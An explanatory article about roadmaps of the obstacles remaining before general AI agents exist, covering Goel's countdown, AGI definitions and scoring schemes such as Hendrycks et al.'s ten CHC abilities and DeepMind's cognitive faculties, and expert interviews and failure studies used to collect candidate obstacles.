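# Roadmaps of the remaining obstacles to general AI agents, and their use in planning research

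## What an obstacle roadmap is and what it is for

An obstacle roadmap sets out the remaining obstacles to building a general agent, an AI system that can pursue goals through many steps across a wide range of tasks and learn new tasks. Researchers use these roadmaps to choose what to study, to forecast progress and to argue in public about how near the goal is. The practice is related to technology roadmapping, an older planning method that first appeared in print in the 1980s, in an account of its use at Motorola.

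Shashwat Goel, whom AIhub lists as a doctoral student in Tübingen, published a short obstacle roadmap, *An Alternative Way to Forecast AGI*, on 29 June 2025 (shash42, 2025). It counts down the capabilities still missing from what he calls "generally-intelligent agents". A capability here means something a system can do reliably enough for others to measure.

### Goel's countdown

Goel gives three reasons for keeping such a count. First, he wants a top-down view, worked out backwards from the end goal, because research papers and product releases improve on what already exists and give little idea of how much remains. He thinks concrete progress happens through this incremental work and does not propose to replace it. Second, the post is a personal reminder of which missing capabilities he considers most critical. Third, he suspects that companies keep similar roadmaps internally and would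 like some of the discussion to happen in the open.

The other reason concerns forecasting. Goel thinks AI progresses through separate breakthroughs rather than along a smooth exponential curve that can be extrapolated. Once researchers find out how to make a model (the trained core of an AI system) learn some capability, scores on the relevant tests rise quickly, but forecasters can infer little from the size of that rise about when the next one will come. He would rather ask which breakthroughs are still needed and form a view on each.

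He states this as a belief and offers no data for it. It could be true even if the totals look smooth, since many sudden steps at scattered dates can add up to a fairly even curve. The countdown also does not give a date by itself. If it is hard to predict when anyone will learn to train a given capability, dating a list of five such capabilities requires five hard predictions.

The roadmap's goal has three parts: generality, agency and intelligence. Generality means being useful for as many tasks and fields as possible. Agency means planning and performing a long chain of actions. Intelligence has a narrower sense than usual here, which is learning new skills from as few experiences as possible. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* illustrates this with driving. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars had logged millions of hours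 and were still working up to motorways and snow.

None of the three parts mentions human performance. Goel uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in his title because readers recognise it, then drops the term because he thinks current systems may already meet some definitions of it and others are too vague to work backwards from. He also thinks "better than humans" is a poor target, because people differ widely and computers already exceed every person at some things, such as storing knowledge, while physical movement comes easily to people and not to machines. He leaves vision, audio and safety out of the post, though he calls them extremely important.

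### The terms behind the list

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set the weights by training the model, first on huge amounts of text and then usually with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In most products, the weights then stay fixed while people use the model.

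Anything else the model needs for a task must fit into the context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at once. The model can learn a new pattern from a few examples in that window. But the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that the window's contents don't change the model's weights, so they are lost when the conversation ends. The essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but cannot form new ones.

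In technical usage, an agent is usually a model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a search or editing a file, and receives the result before choosing the next. The software around the model is called the harness. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes it as organising tool use, memory and the history of interactions.

*FutureSim* (2026), a test in which agents forecast world events replayed day by day, shows how much depends on the harness. The agents must return to many open questions and search a growing collection of documents, while leaving room in the context window for reasoning. The baseline harness therefore lets them store notes, with general lessons (such as a tendency to overconfidence) kept separate from evidence on a single question. *FutureSim* reports that in long runs, agents put off summarising until too late,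 lose evidence when the harness compresses the context, and then repeatedly rediscover the same information.

FutureSim is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks usually stand in for something harder to measure, and the substitute is often easier for AI than the real thing. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* gives the examples of chess as a proxy for thinking and the bar exam as a proxy for practising law.

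### What the countdown contains

Goel's contents list begins with generality of knowledge, under the heading "AI 2024". The first part then covers the frontier, where he already sees progress:

- reasoning, which he divides into algorithmic and Bayesian, roughly the difference between carrying out a procedure and revising degrees of belief as evidence arrives
- information seeking, or finding out what one does not yet know
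- tool use, the operation of other software
- "year-long action horizons", which he splits into long-horizon input, with memory as the need, and long-horizon output
- multi-agent systems, in which several agents share the work.

Researchers already measure some of this. On the input side, the survey *Work Agents* (2026) describes LongMemEval, which tests memory with questions about long, dated records of conversations between a user and an assistant. On the output side, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time human experts need for it, and estimates the length at which an agent reaches a given success rate.

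A second part was meant to cover the capabilities that would add intelligence in Goel's narrow sense, which he thought might take longer. Goel called the post "a living document" in a Hacker News note, copied on frontpage. But on 22 April 2026, almost ten months after publication, the contents list on LessWrong still had "TBA" beside the second part, so the roadmap did not yet cover the third of the goal that is furthest from present systems.

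### Obstacles and bottlenecks

Goel uses "bottlenecks" for everything that remains on the way to the goal, but it is useful to distinguish bottlenecks from other obstacles. An obstacle is any missing capability or unsolved technical problem that someone says stands between present systems and general agents. A bottleneck is an obstacle that limits overall performance now, so removing it alone would noticeably raise performance.

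The difference matters because an obstacle can become a bottleneck without changing. *CEO-Bench* (2026) starts from the question of what to expect of agents "after the local task is no longer the bottleneck". It puts an agent in charge of a simulated business where revenue arrives on billing cycles, research takes days to weeks, and mistakes show up later as lost customers. An agent that cannot yet carry out single tasks would gain little there from better long-range strategy. Once it does single tasks well, weak strategy holds the business back. A list of obstacles would have the same two entries at both times, so it would not show which one was the bottleneck.

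Authors do not always make this distinction so strictly. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp and Pakhomov, 2026) derives seven "bottlenecks" from the demands of work that lasts days or weeks. It then reports a ten-day campaign in which an agent built to address all seven reproduced a published reinforcement-learning result, with a human attending once a day. The agent continued its work each time its context was reset, and operating notes it wrote early changed its later behaviour although its weights stayed the same. This is good evidence that files outside the model can partly serve as memory, at least over ten days and on one project. But a run of the whole design cannot show which of the seven problems had been limiting performance, which would require removing them one at a time.

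### Four forms of map

A roadmap can present the same obstacles as a list, an ordered sequence, a scorecard or a graph, and the format affects what a reader can learn from them. Suppose someone wants an agent to keep a small firm's books for a year and sees four obstacles: finding missing information, remembering earlier months, correcting its own mistakes, and improving with practice. The scores below are invented.

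| Form | The bookkeeping agent |
|---|---|
| List | Information seeking; memory; error correction; learning from practice |
| Ordered sequence | 1. Information seeking. 2. Memory. 3. Error correction. 4. Learning from practice |
| Scorecard (out of 100) | Information seeking 80; memory 30; error correction 40; learning from practice 10; average 40 |
| Graph | Memory → error correction → learning from practice → goal; information seeking → goal |

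A bare list of obstacles states only what its author thinks is missing. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a sceptic's post, names six: hierarchical planning, continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after the main training has ended), learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It also claims that large language models have made no progress on any of them. Readers can't check such a claim from a bare list, because the list includes no test for any item.

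An ordered sequence, such as Goel's countdown, adds a claim about what comes first, which events can prove wrong. A scorecard adds a measure of how much is left. For example, AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* describes a scheme that weights ten abilities equally and puts GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, roughly halfway to AGI. Averages like this hide bottlenecks. In the bookkeeping example, raising memory from 30 to 50 lifts the average by five points, and so does raising information seeking from 80 to 100. If the agent fails mainly because it forgets, only the first change will help the firm much.

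A directed graph, a diagram of points joined by arrows, records which obstacle depends on which. An arrow runs from memory to error correction because a wrong invoice from January may come to light in March, when an agent without memory cannot tell what it did. Nijkamp and Pakhomov similarly argue that an agent must run continually without forgetting before it can learn continually. The graph also shows that no other obstacle depends on information seeking, so a separate team could work on it in parallel, although its place at the start of the sequence suggests that the others depend on it.

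Graphs are the most informative of these forms and the rarest. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) found that nobody had yet mapped the routes to human-level AI as a directed graph. Graphs may be rare partly because their authors must defend every arrow as well as every item.

### Roadmaps in industry

Manufacturers faced a similar problem earlier, with more at stake commercially. Phaal and Muller (2007) describe technology roadmapping as one of the most widely used management techniques for supporting innovation and strategy, and insist that a roadmap's purpose should determine its structure. Phaal, Farrukh and Probert (2004) distinguish eight purposes, from product planning to the integration of technologies, and eight graphical formats, including tables, flow charts and plain text.

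The standard account of the procedure is *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. It divides the procedure into three phases. In the preliminary phase, the organisers find a sponsor and settle the scope. In the development phase, they choose the product the roadmap is about, set the requirements it must meet, and turn these into targets for each technology area. They then identify alternative technologies with a timeline for each, recommend which to pursue, and write the report. The follow-up phase consists of critiquing and validating the roadmap, planning how to carry it out, and reviewing it at intervals. Garcia and Bray complain that companies had always focused on the finished roadmap and neglected the process that produces it.

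When a whole industry makes a roadmap, the participants must also agree on common performance targets, the alternatives and milestones for meeting them, and a common path for research and development, according to Garcia in *Introduction to technology roadmapping*. Her example is the American semiconductor industry, whose roadmapping process culminated in a workshop in 1992. The effort later became international, and the title pages of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition* list five sponsoring industry associations, from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States.

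The semiconductor roadmap (ITRS) used colour to mark the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. Its tables listed physical quantities, such as the thickness of an insulating layer in a transistor, with the value that chips would need in each coming year. In the 1999 edition, Semiconductor Digest reported, a white cell meant "solutions exist", yellow meant "solutions being pursued" and red meant "no known solutions". Suppliers of equipment and materials could see where the industry needed a breakthrough and by when. The edition that followed the 2000 update placed most of the areas marked "Manufacturable solutions are not known" within five years' reach.

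### Why AI is a harder case

A red cell marks a specific target that the industry does not know how to meet. In this case, the industry knew how thin the layer had to be and in which year, but not how to make it. In *Bringing the Fuzzy Front End into Focus*, another paper from Sandia, Beck, Boyack and colleagues write that planning is relatively straightforward under such conditions, because the organisation has a history in the field, understands its competitors and knows where it is going. They use the term "fuzzy front-end" for the opposite condition, which they associate with new ventures and technologies whose applications are still at an early stage.

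General agents fit that second description, starting with how the product is defined. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said in an interview that "the year of agents" would more likely take a decade. Only the day before, the software developer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) worked out that they were using different definitions. By "agent", Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern one could hire, while Willison prefers another sense of the word. They could agree on the facts about existing systems and still list different things as missing. The second step of the industrial procedure, setting requirements for the product, therefore has no agreed starting point here.

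The route to a general agent is also unknown. Such an agent may come from extending present language models or from some other design, whereas a chip maker could start from the existing transistor and ask what would stop it from shrinking further. An obstacle on one route may not exist on another. For instance, an agent that learned continually by updating its weights might have less need of an elaborate system of files. After a 2009 workshop failed to agree on a roadmap to human-level AI, its organisers compared the goal to a mountain peak with many paths up, where it is hard to tell from below which path is easiest.

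Gruetzemacher and Paradice conclude from this that conventional roadmapping fails for human-level AI, because the field is trying to build an artificial mind and is unlike any other. One unsuccessful workshop is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. They propose something more modest, a map that shows many intersecting routes, which they think would be worth having even if it did not lead straight to the goal.

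## Fixing the end goal and dividing it into capabilities

Working backwards means asking, for each proposed obstacle, whether a system could reach the goal without overcoming it. That question can't be answered unless the goal is concrete enough. Goel's aim of being useful for as many tasks and fields as possible sets no threshold, so it gives no way to decide whether hearing, for example, belongs on his list. Hearing would be necessary if the goal were an agent that answers a firm's telephone, but not if it were one that keeps the firm's books.

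Calling the goal "AGI" does not settle such questions either, because people use the label for different goals. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examines the claim that current generative systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on human ability profiles, levels of capability or efficiency in learning new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence about how much labour the systems replace. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so another scorer might reach different conclusions about some of them.

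The choice of goal also affects the forecast dates. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys in which the median forecast for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers is 2047, while full automation of labour reaches a 50% chance only by 2116. Some of that gap may come from how the questions were worded, since the two goals sound similar. Still, replacing one goal with the other would move the end of a roadmap by almost seventy years.

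Roadmap authors can define the goal by the work a system can do, the parts of a design they want to build, or a list of human cognitive abilities. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports a similar split among definitions of AGI, which may be based on benchmark results, internal workings or economic impact.

### Work as the goal

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test in 2005. According to the summary in Tran's *AGI*, an AI system is general enough if it could do the jobs that people get hired for, including new ones. To turn this into a roadmap, a planner would pick a range of jobs, break them into tasks and list where present systems fail. Nursing and plumbing would add manual dexterity to the list, and the requirement to do new jobs would add learning. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* lists gaps of this kind in frontier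 models, including doing novel research, leading a company and making a sandwich.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo defines the goal by a length of time instead of a list of jobs. His "t-AGI" outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert gets time t. A one-minute AGI must answer questions about a short passage, a one-hour AGI must sit exams and write short articles, and a one-month AGI must supervise large projects. METR's time horizon is also based on human working time, but it covers only METR's own tasks, so reaching a one-hour horizon is a much narrower achievement than being a one-hour AGI.

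Definitions based on work stay close to what users care about, but they don't show which capabilities are missing. An agent that fails as a bookkeeper may have forgotten January's invoices, misread a scanned receipt or planned the month badly, and its employer would see much the same result in each case. Ngo's scale helps a little more with diagnosis because its steps correspond to longer and longer tasks. If a system beats experts at one-hour tasks but loses to them at one-day tasks, its developers can ask what the longer tasks require that the shorter ones don't.

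### A design as the goal

A researcher who already has a design in mind can use its parts as the list of capabilities. Yann LeCun's proposed architecture and the Alberta Plan, a reinforcement-learning research programme, both allow this. Each part that nobody can yet build becomes an obstacle, and the connections between parts show which ones depend on others.

Such a list is only as good as the design. For instance, a design may include a memory module when files in a harness would be enough for the agent to recall events from two months earlier.

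### The ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". To make this measurable, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of factor analysis. In factor analysis, researchers give many people many tests and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. They treat each group as a sign of an underlying ability. CHC theory arranges these abilities in three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom.

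Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten abilities from the broad level and weight each at 10% to reward breadth. They leave out physical abilities such as movement and touch. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six excluded physical or sensory domains. Hendrycks and colleagues also keep economic value out of their definition. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated $100 billion in profit as the mark of AGI, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone generates billions without being generally intelligent.

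| Ability (10 points each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
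| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new experiences, such as yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, avoiding invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

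The tests describe tasks and give examples, and anyone can administer them by hand using the best questions available at the time. To test retrieval, an examiner might ask about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the system should answer that he never fought there. In a test of reasoning, the system must infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its earlier attempts. This open format should make it harder for developers to train a model on the answers. But it also leaves much to the examiner's judgment, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to reach different scores.

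GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with 23 of those points coming from reasoning, mathematics, auditory processing, and reading and writing. Both models scored zero on memory storage, which is tested by asking about details from earlier sessions, such as the name of a person the system met yesterday or the plot of a film from last weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues call storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck. The scores show that the ability is missing, but not how much a system would improve by gaining it.

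On 19 August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model* also relies on the original paper's scores. These scores date from 2025 at the latest, so they are a poor guide to which gaps remain in late 2026.

The ten scores also overlap, so weighting them equally does not give equal weight to the underlying problems. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Laura Hiscott report in their AI Frontiers article that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they get the puzzles as text descriptions. They therefore suspect that perception limits models on such puzzles more than logic does. GPT-5 loses six points on visual processing, three on visual working memory and two on induction. Weak vision could thus account for up to 11 of the 43 points it lacks, although visual processing is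 nominally worth only 10.

### What a single score assumes

Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. The arithmetic mean (the sum of the scores divided by ten) is 90%. The geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is 0%, because one score is zero. The table shows how both means change as the tenth ability improves, along with the harmonic mean (ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores) and the lowest single score.

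| Tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With an arithmetic mean, abilities can replace one another at a constant rate, so ten more points in mathematics make up for ten fewer in memory, however low the memory score is. A geometric mean depends on proportional change, so doubling a weak ability's score raises the overall score as much as doubling a strong one's, and a zero in any ability makes the overall score zero. If the overall score is the lowest individual score, strength in other abilities cannot make up for the weakest one.

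The right assumption depends on the work. A lack of long-term memory hardly matters for a system that answers one question per conversation, but it would make the bookkeeping agent useless.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, criticises the arithmetic mean because it lets strong abilities hide severe weaknesses. He uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

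Here s₁ to sₙ are the ability scores. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. His starting total for GPT-5 is one point higher than the 57% given above.

These figures depend on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for storage, which would make its geometric mean zero. To avoid this, he replaces zeros with one millionth and reports a mean of 16%. A replacement value a thousand times smaller would have halved that figure.

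Small grading differences matter just as much. Hendrycks and colleagues list GPT-5's storage score as 0% in their table but describe it as "near 0%" in their discussion. If it were 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% rather than 0%. People who grade these tests by hand can't be expected to tell 0% from 1% reliably.

Fourati also notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, since percentages on unrelated scales need not match.

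Hendrycks and colleagues concede in their paper's discussion of limitations that the total score, which they provide for convenience, could mislead. In their example, a system scores 90% in total but has no memory storage, so it would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile and accept that other weights could be reasonable. Khoja and Hiscott go further and write that a full system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link, which supports summarizing a system by its lowest score rather than its mean.

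The choice of mean affects only the measurement of partial progress, because all the means agree at 100%, when every ability is complete. Near 100%, even the arithmetic mean leaves little room for high scores on some abilities to make up for a low score on another. A system needs at least 50% on every ability to reach 95%, the threshold that Khoja and Hiscott use in their forecast.

### Whether the division fits machines

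CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people, and the abilities of AI systems may divide differently. A language model can have a vast store of facts but be unable to add to it, which would be very unusual in a person. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) discusses an analysis by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models and 12 tests, and argues that correlations among such scores do not establish the CHC division for AI systems. The correlations show which results go together in the models tested, but not why, and later models may not show the same pattern. The ten abilities may therefore be a good checklist of what people can do but not a good guide to what a machine needs.

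A LessWrong post, *a bad definition of agi*, criticizes the score of zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues disabled external tools for that test because they think tools can hide gaps, and without tools a model with fixed weights could hardly score above zero. They use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a strength makes up for a weakness, such as using a long context window in place of long-term memory. They argue that this substitution takes a lot of computation and fails once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

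The post raises the objection that chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, may be a contortion too. It uses writing to make up for weak logic, and the tests let GPT-5 use it. The objection is fair because chain of thought also takes extra computation, so that alone cannot separate a workaround from a real ability. Nijkamp and Pakhomov's agent kept notes in files during its ten-day campaign, and it has some long-term memory only if those files count as part of the system. Otherwise, memory stays in full on the roadmap's list of missing capabilities.

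### Google DeepMind's division

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, also divide general intelligence into ten, which they call cognitive faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
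- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing impulses.

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

For general agents, the most important difference from the CHC-based list is the place of planning. Hendrycks and colleagues put it under on-the-spot reasoning, where it is worth one point out of a hundred. DeepMind's framework groups it with inhibition and cognitive flexibility in one of its ten faculties. Understanding other people's mental states is worth two points in the CHC-based scheme, while social cognition is a separate faculty in DeepMind's. Mathematics and literacy together make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, but neither has its own faculty in DeepMind's framework. DeepMind also includes motor control and tool use, under generation. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of the ten because it partly depends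 on hardware and networks, but they want evaluators to measure it for every faculty.

They also separate learning from memory. An agent has a learning problem if it cannot learn a new accounting rule, and a memory problem if it learns the rule but forgets it a week later. Hendrycks and colleagues put both under memory storage. The finer division is more useful to a research team, which might fix one problem without fixing the other.

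Burnell and colleagues propose comparing each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions and with the same tools. The resulting profile shows the percentage of people the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties. They do not combine these percentages into a total. In their account, a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses, and a system above it on all ten can match at least half the sample on each. As with the lowest score in the example above, strengths in one faculty do not make up for weaknesses in another.

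The framework counts built-in tools as part of the system, because developers often do not disclose a system's inner workings and its parts may be hard to separate. Burnell and colleagues admit that this complicates individual tests. If a system can search the internet, a history question measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They leave such cases to the designers of each test, so the dispute over GPT-5's memory would arise again under this framework.

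So far the framework is mostly a plan. Its published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a hackathon to build the missing evaluations. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work. Until then, a low score identifies an obstacle to matching people that may or may not limit a working agent.

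### One system and several lists

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how much the list of obstacles depends on the goal. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* judges the model by the consultancy's August 2025 definition, under which AGI pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools.

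Forrester points to Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, where the model wrote its own software libraries while playing. It scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory features, but it lost what it had learned when the run ended. Forrester also finds that today's models do not adapt to a person's preferences over months or build up shared context as a colleague would.

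The table below applies different goals to this description. All entries except those in Forrester's row are inferences, since none of these sources scores Astra on the other definitions.

| Goal | Obstacles that remain for Astra |
|---|---|
| The ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues | Long-term memory storage, if tools are off; the other nine need new scores |
| The ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues | Lasting learning; others unknown until tests exist |
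| Forrester's "competent AGI" | None, though collaboration is weak |
| Nilsson's employment test | Learning on the job over months, shared context with colleagues, physical work |
| A high score on ARC-AGI-3 | Almost none with OpenAI's memory features; a good deal with the standard harness |

Lasting learning appears in several rows, so it is a safer research choice for someone unsure of the goal. Physical work appears only under the employment test, because the CHC-based definition excludes it and the other goals either do not depend on it or do not test it. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) similarly separates a system's cognitive endowment, which CHC-based tests measure, from its autonomy in use, which includes tool use, self-revision and economic output.

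Forrester's row is empty largely because its threshold is low. "Competent AGI" needs to work only within a specific domain and under close supervision, and Forrester judges that Astra barely meets two of its three criteria. A roadmap to Forrester's next stage, "independent" AGI, would probably have to list lasting learning and collaboration as obstacles again, even though Astra had not changed.

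## Collecting candidate obstacles

The main ways to find candidate obstacles are to ask experts what is missing, to watch working agents fail, and to work out from theory or human psychology what a general agent would need. However, experts tend to name problems from their own field, a failed task could have several causes, and a theory can require abilities that an agent of another design would never use. Making the first list too long does little harm because later tests can remove items, whereas an obstacle left off the list won't be tested at all.

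### Asking experts

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 about the limits of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks and underlies today's language models. Earlier surveys had asked when human-level AI would arrive. In one, the combined answers of 352 machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance of it arriving within 45 years, but some respondents were confident it would come within a decade and others gave it only a 10% chance this century. These forecasts don't show what the respondents think is missing, so Cremer asked for reasons instead.

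She gave every expert the same goal, a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities that economically relevant work requires. No such tests existed, so each expert could decide which abilities to include.

Cremer chose the sample to collect a wide range of arguments, so the number of interviewees who held a view is weak evidence of how common it is. She spoke to eight machine-learning specialists, seven computer scientists, three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. They ranged from PhD candidates to professors and came from universities and companies. Most worked in or near London, Oxford, Cambridge, San Francisco or Berkeley. Cremer also preferred people who were already familiar with the idea of human-level AI, which may have left out researchers who consider the question pointless.

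The interviews were semi-structured and lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Cremer had a set of core questions but could follow up on whatever came up. She asked what deep learning would never be able to do, why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper, and whether the expert saw limitations that others seemed to miss. She adapted the questions to each expert, so she didn't ask philosophers about technical attacks on neural networks or machine-learning researchers about child development.

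Cremer then coded the interviews, which means labelling passages by topic and looking for patterns, without fixing the categories beforehand. She recorded every limitation in the expert's own terms, even when two looked like the same problem, and ended up with 40. In an earlier table, apparently from the same interviews, Cremer and Whittlestone, in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, turn the limitations into 34 capabilities that deep learning had yet to achieve. They include:

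- causal reasoning, or detecting causal relations in data and generalising from them
- object permanence, or representing things as still there when they are out of sight
- flexible memory, or storing knowledge in a form that is usable in new tasks
- hierarchical decomposition, or breaking tasks and objects into smaller parts
- grammar, or building and analysing sentences correctly
- interpretability, or people's ability to understand what happens inside a network
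- conscious perception, or experiencing the world from a first-person perspective.

These items differ greatly in kind. Grammar stopped being a problem for language models long ago. Researchers want interpretability, but an agent might work well without it. Conscious perception has no agreed test. The list is mixed because Cremer chose to record whatever the experts named, which was reasonable for a first collection but leaves a lot of sorting to whoever uses it.

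Cremer also looked for issues that optimists and pessimists both raised in support of opposite conclusions. She found five:

- **Abstraction:** Do present networks form abstract representations effectively?
- **Generalisation:** Is their ability to generalise a reason for optimism about deep learning?
- **Explanatory models:** Does a system need compact causal models of its environment, and can deep learning produce them?
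- **Emergence of planning:** Will agents develop long-term, hierarchical planning if their training environment is complex enough?
- **Intervention:** Does learning require acting on a complex, real environment, and can deep learning support this?

Someone who lists planning as an obstacle on a roadmap may mean that present systems can't plan, that general agents need to, or that more data and computing power won't solve the problem. Optimists in the interviews often accepted that a limitation existed, but expected existing methods to overcome it or thought that intelligence didn't require the missing ability. Pessimists more often thought that overcoming the limitation would take new ideas. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore both list planning and still disagree about whether it needs a new research programme.

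Cremer and Whittlestone warn that machine-learning researchers may overrate the areas they work on, while experts from other fields may not know what current systems can do. They recommend asking people about what they know best. Machine-learning researchers can describe the limits of the methods they use, and psychologists can name important human abilities that they don't see in machines. Neither group is trained to identify milestones on the way to human-level AI. Differences in vocabulary remain a problem even with this approach. Cremer noticed that her experts seemed to use words such as "abstraction" and "generalisation" in different senses, so two people who named the same obstacle may not have meant the same thing.

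For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The interviews were about AI systems that could contribute meaningfully to the development of frontier AI models, a narrower goal than general AI agents. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were academics.

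Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then becomes more autonomous and eventually makes scientific discoveries. Field and colleagues divide this path into three stages:

1. AI speeds up researchers' work, but the need for human oversight still limits the pace.
2. AI handles parts of a research project by itself while people keep control of its direction.
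3. AI carries out complete research cycles independently.

In four interviews, participants proposed measuring progress by task length. The range ran from software tasks of one to two hours, which they thought systems could do in 2025, to research projects of 40 hours or more.

These milestones describe what an observer would see as AI took over more of the research, whereas most of the items from Cremer's interviews are obstacles, or possible reasons why AI can't do so. To turn the milestones into obstacles, the interviewer has to ask what goes wrong between the second hour of a task and the fortieth.

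The agreement among 17 of the 25 participants is also weaker evidence than it looks. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may take the automation of research more seriously than those who did not. The researchers found seven participants by searching the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on related topics, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. But they also asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which should have widened the range of views somewhat.

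### Studying failed work

To collect obstacles from failures, researchers give agents tasks that resemble the goal, record what goes wrong and sort the failures into types. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a test of this kind, built from 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video production. The projects had taken human professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Evaluators compared the agents' work with the professionals' and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. Manus, the best of the six agents, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

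Mazeika and colleagues then grouped the evaluators' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations. The shares below add up to more than 100% because one piece of work can have several problems.

| Problem | Share of the agents' work |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work, such as missing parts or truncated videos | 35.7% |
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

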